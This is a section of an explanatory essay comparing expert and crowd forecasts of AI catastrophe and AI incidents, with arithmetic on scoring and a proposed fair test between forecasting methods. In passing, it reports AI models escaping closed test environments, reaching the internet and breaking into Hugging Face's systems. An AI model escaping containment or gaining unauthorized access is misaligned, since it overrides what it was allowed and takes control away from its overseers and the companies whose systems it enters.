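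### Why the Delphi figures are high

The Delphi experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, assuming no new safety measures. If these were 18 independent risks of 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate that chance, and they warn against combining the figures this way because the same event could count under several risks. For instance, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

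Their definition of catastrophe also includes harm that isn't measured in deaths or money, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. This matters for risks like the concentration of power, which the experts put at 18%. Earlier tournament forecasts for 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%, but Saeri and colleagues point out that those forecasts were for catastrophes on the scale of 800 million deaths instead of one million.

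The format of the question probably raised the figures as well. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone who had no idea and divided the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%, close to the highest average in the study. The results are also means, whereas LEAP reports medians. If nine experts say 1% and one says 50%, the mean is 5.9% and the median is 1%. Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. An insurer can use them to decide which risks to examine first, but shouldn't use 21.5% to set a premium.

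### Forecasts that depend on progress

LEAP collected separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress to account for uncertainty about capabilities. In 2030, AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 with slow progress, and at 5% and 10% with rapid progress.

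These forecasts show how much an error about capabilities should change the median expert's estimate of the risk. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities, someone who gave rapid progress a 20% chance would put the risk by 2050 at 1.8%, and someone who gave it 80% would put it at 4.2%. Those estimates differ by a factor of 2.3, far smaller than the factor of 170 between the concerned experts and the skeptics.

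Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. Steinhardt's historical rate of 0.2% a year would give about 14% over the same period without AI. The panel therefore either thinks the world has become much safer from wars, famines and epidemics, or didn't start from the historical record.

### Scored forecasts of AI incidents

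A few forecasts of actual AI incidents can now be checked. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked Metaculus users whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The users gave it a probability of about 1%, and it didn't happen. The autumn 2025 figures in the table appeared beside this question.

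Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) took forecasts on December 9 and 10, 2024, about the remaining three weeks of the year. The crowd said 5%, no break-in was reported, and the forecast earned 93 points on a scale where 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. That score is weak evidence of skill, because someone with no knowledge of AI could have earned nearly 99 by forecasting 1%. If a break-in had been reported, 5% would have scored about −330 and 1% about −560. At a constant rate, a 5% chance in those three weeks amounts to about 57% in a year. Some forecasters may have expected break-ins that often, but others may have used 5% to mean "unlikely".

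RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) set a much lower threshold for harm, such as a two-hour outage or a loss of over $1 million. But the attack also had to disrupt infrastructure in one of 19 countries before July 1, 2026, and a credible source had to attribute it to a state. The crowd's final forecast was 4%, and the event didn't happen. That forecast is a poor test because there was almost no time left for an attack. The crowd's estimate in December 2025, with six months to go, would be a better one.

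The three forecasts together give a 90% chance that none of the events would happen. Forecasts of 20% for each event would have given that result a 51% chance, so the actual result was less than twice as likely under the crowds' forecasts.

Forecasts of AI break-ins are a more interesting test because break-ins occurred in 2026. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) asked about systems outside an AI's designated environment. In November 2025, the median answer of 16 forecasters was November 2028, with a one-in-four chance of a date before April 8, 2027. At a constant rate, that one-in-four chance implies about a 13% chance by mid-July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. If that break-in meets the question's definition, a forecaster who had given it a 40% chance by then would score better than the crowd, having given it about three times the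 probability. The break-in would count against the crowd's estimate, but events with a 13% chance happen fairly often.

The exact date depends on what counts as access. Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the same unreleased OpenAI model had escaped closed test environments on other occasions without hacking another company. Anthropic had also reported that its Mythos model escaped a closed test environment and reached the internet. Counting these cases might put the first event before July, but a strict reading would exclude them. Anthropic's January break-in fits even a strict reading, but nobody could have used it to score a forecast until September.

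Most forecasts made since July have not resolved yet. Metaculus users gave a 7% chance to a confirmed theft of OpenAI's model weights, and that question should resolve at the end of December 2026. If nobody confirms a theft, the outcome will favor a forecast of 7% over one of 20% by a factor of only 1.16.

### A fair test between the views

A useful comparison would avoid very rare events. Distinguishing a 2% probability from a 5% one takes 400 independent questions, while distinguishing 10% from 25%, which is the same ratio, takes about 65. Counts are better still. If a kind of incident happens either two or five times a month, four months should produce about 8 or 20 events, the same numbers expected from 400 questions at 2% or 5%.

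Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) asked how many entries about health care and drugs the OECD's monitor would record from February to May 2026, and specified which filter to use and when to read the total. Because the monitor depends on news coverage, a forecaster who is good at predicting coverage could beat one who is good at predicting harm. Audits of agent runs would provide better answers to questions about agent incidents.

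Before the period starts, supporters of each view would submit a number for every question and the method that produced it. Those using the counting rule would state their prior, those borrowing a rate would name its reference class, those fitting a trend would fix the rule for refitting it, and those using a causal model would provide test results from before the period. Otherwise people could adjust their methods after seeing the outcomes, as happened with the intervals in the backtests of incident counts. The organizers should also score a no-change rule and a simple trend, since individual participants in the tournament couldn't beat them.

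People who refuse to give a single probability could still take part by giving a range for each count. One way to score a 90% range is to add its width to 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses it. Lower scores are better, so forecasters can't win by giving ranges too broad to be wrong. Suppose one forecaster predicts 10 to 20 incidents and another predicts 5 to 40. If there are 15, they score 10 and 35, and the narrower range wins. If there are 25, they score 110 and 35.

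The test would also have to include several releases of much more capable models, because a trend should do well between such releases and a causal model should do better just after one. A short test would mostly reward whichever method suited the conditions at the time. Organizers should count causes as well as incidents, so that many incidents caused by one supplier's mistake don't determine the result.

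Even then, the results would apply most directly to common incidents. Forecasters could extend them to more severe incidents by predicting counts at several levels of severity, such as losses above $1 million, $10 million and $100 million. If a method repeatedly uses the number of smaller losses to predict the number of larger ones accurately, an insurer has some reason to trust it one level higher. The insurer would have much less reason to trust it for an incident that kills a million people, which might happen in an entirely different way.

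A question's wording needs as much care as its scoring. LEAP's forecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, but it would have counted if the question had been about restrictions on access.

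LEAP's cybercrime forecasts are close to a fair test of expert judgment against trend extrapolation, though they cover much more than AI. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. If they kept growing at that rate, they would reach about $27 billion in 2026 and $87 billion in 2031. The median expert predicted $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress, and $31 billion and $70 billion with rapid progress. Actual losses in 2026 will do little to show whether the trend or the experts were more accurate, but by 2031 the trend is well above the median forecast in both scenarios.
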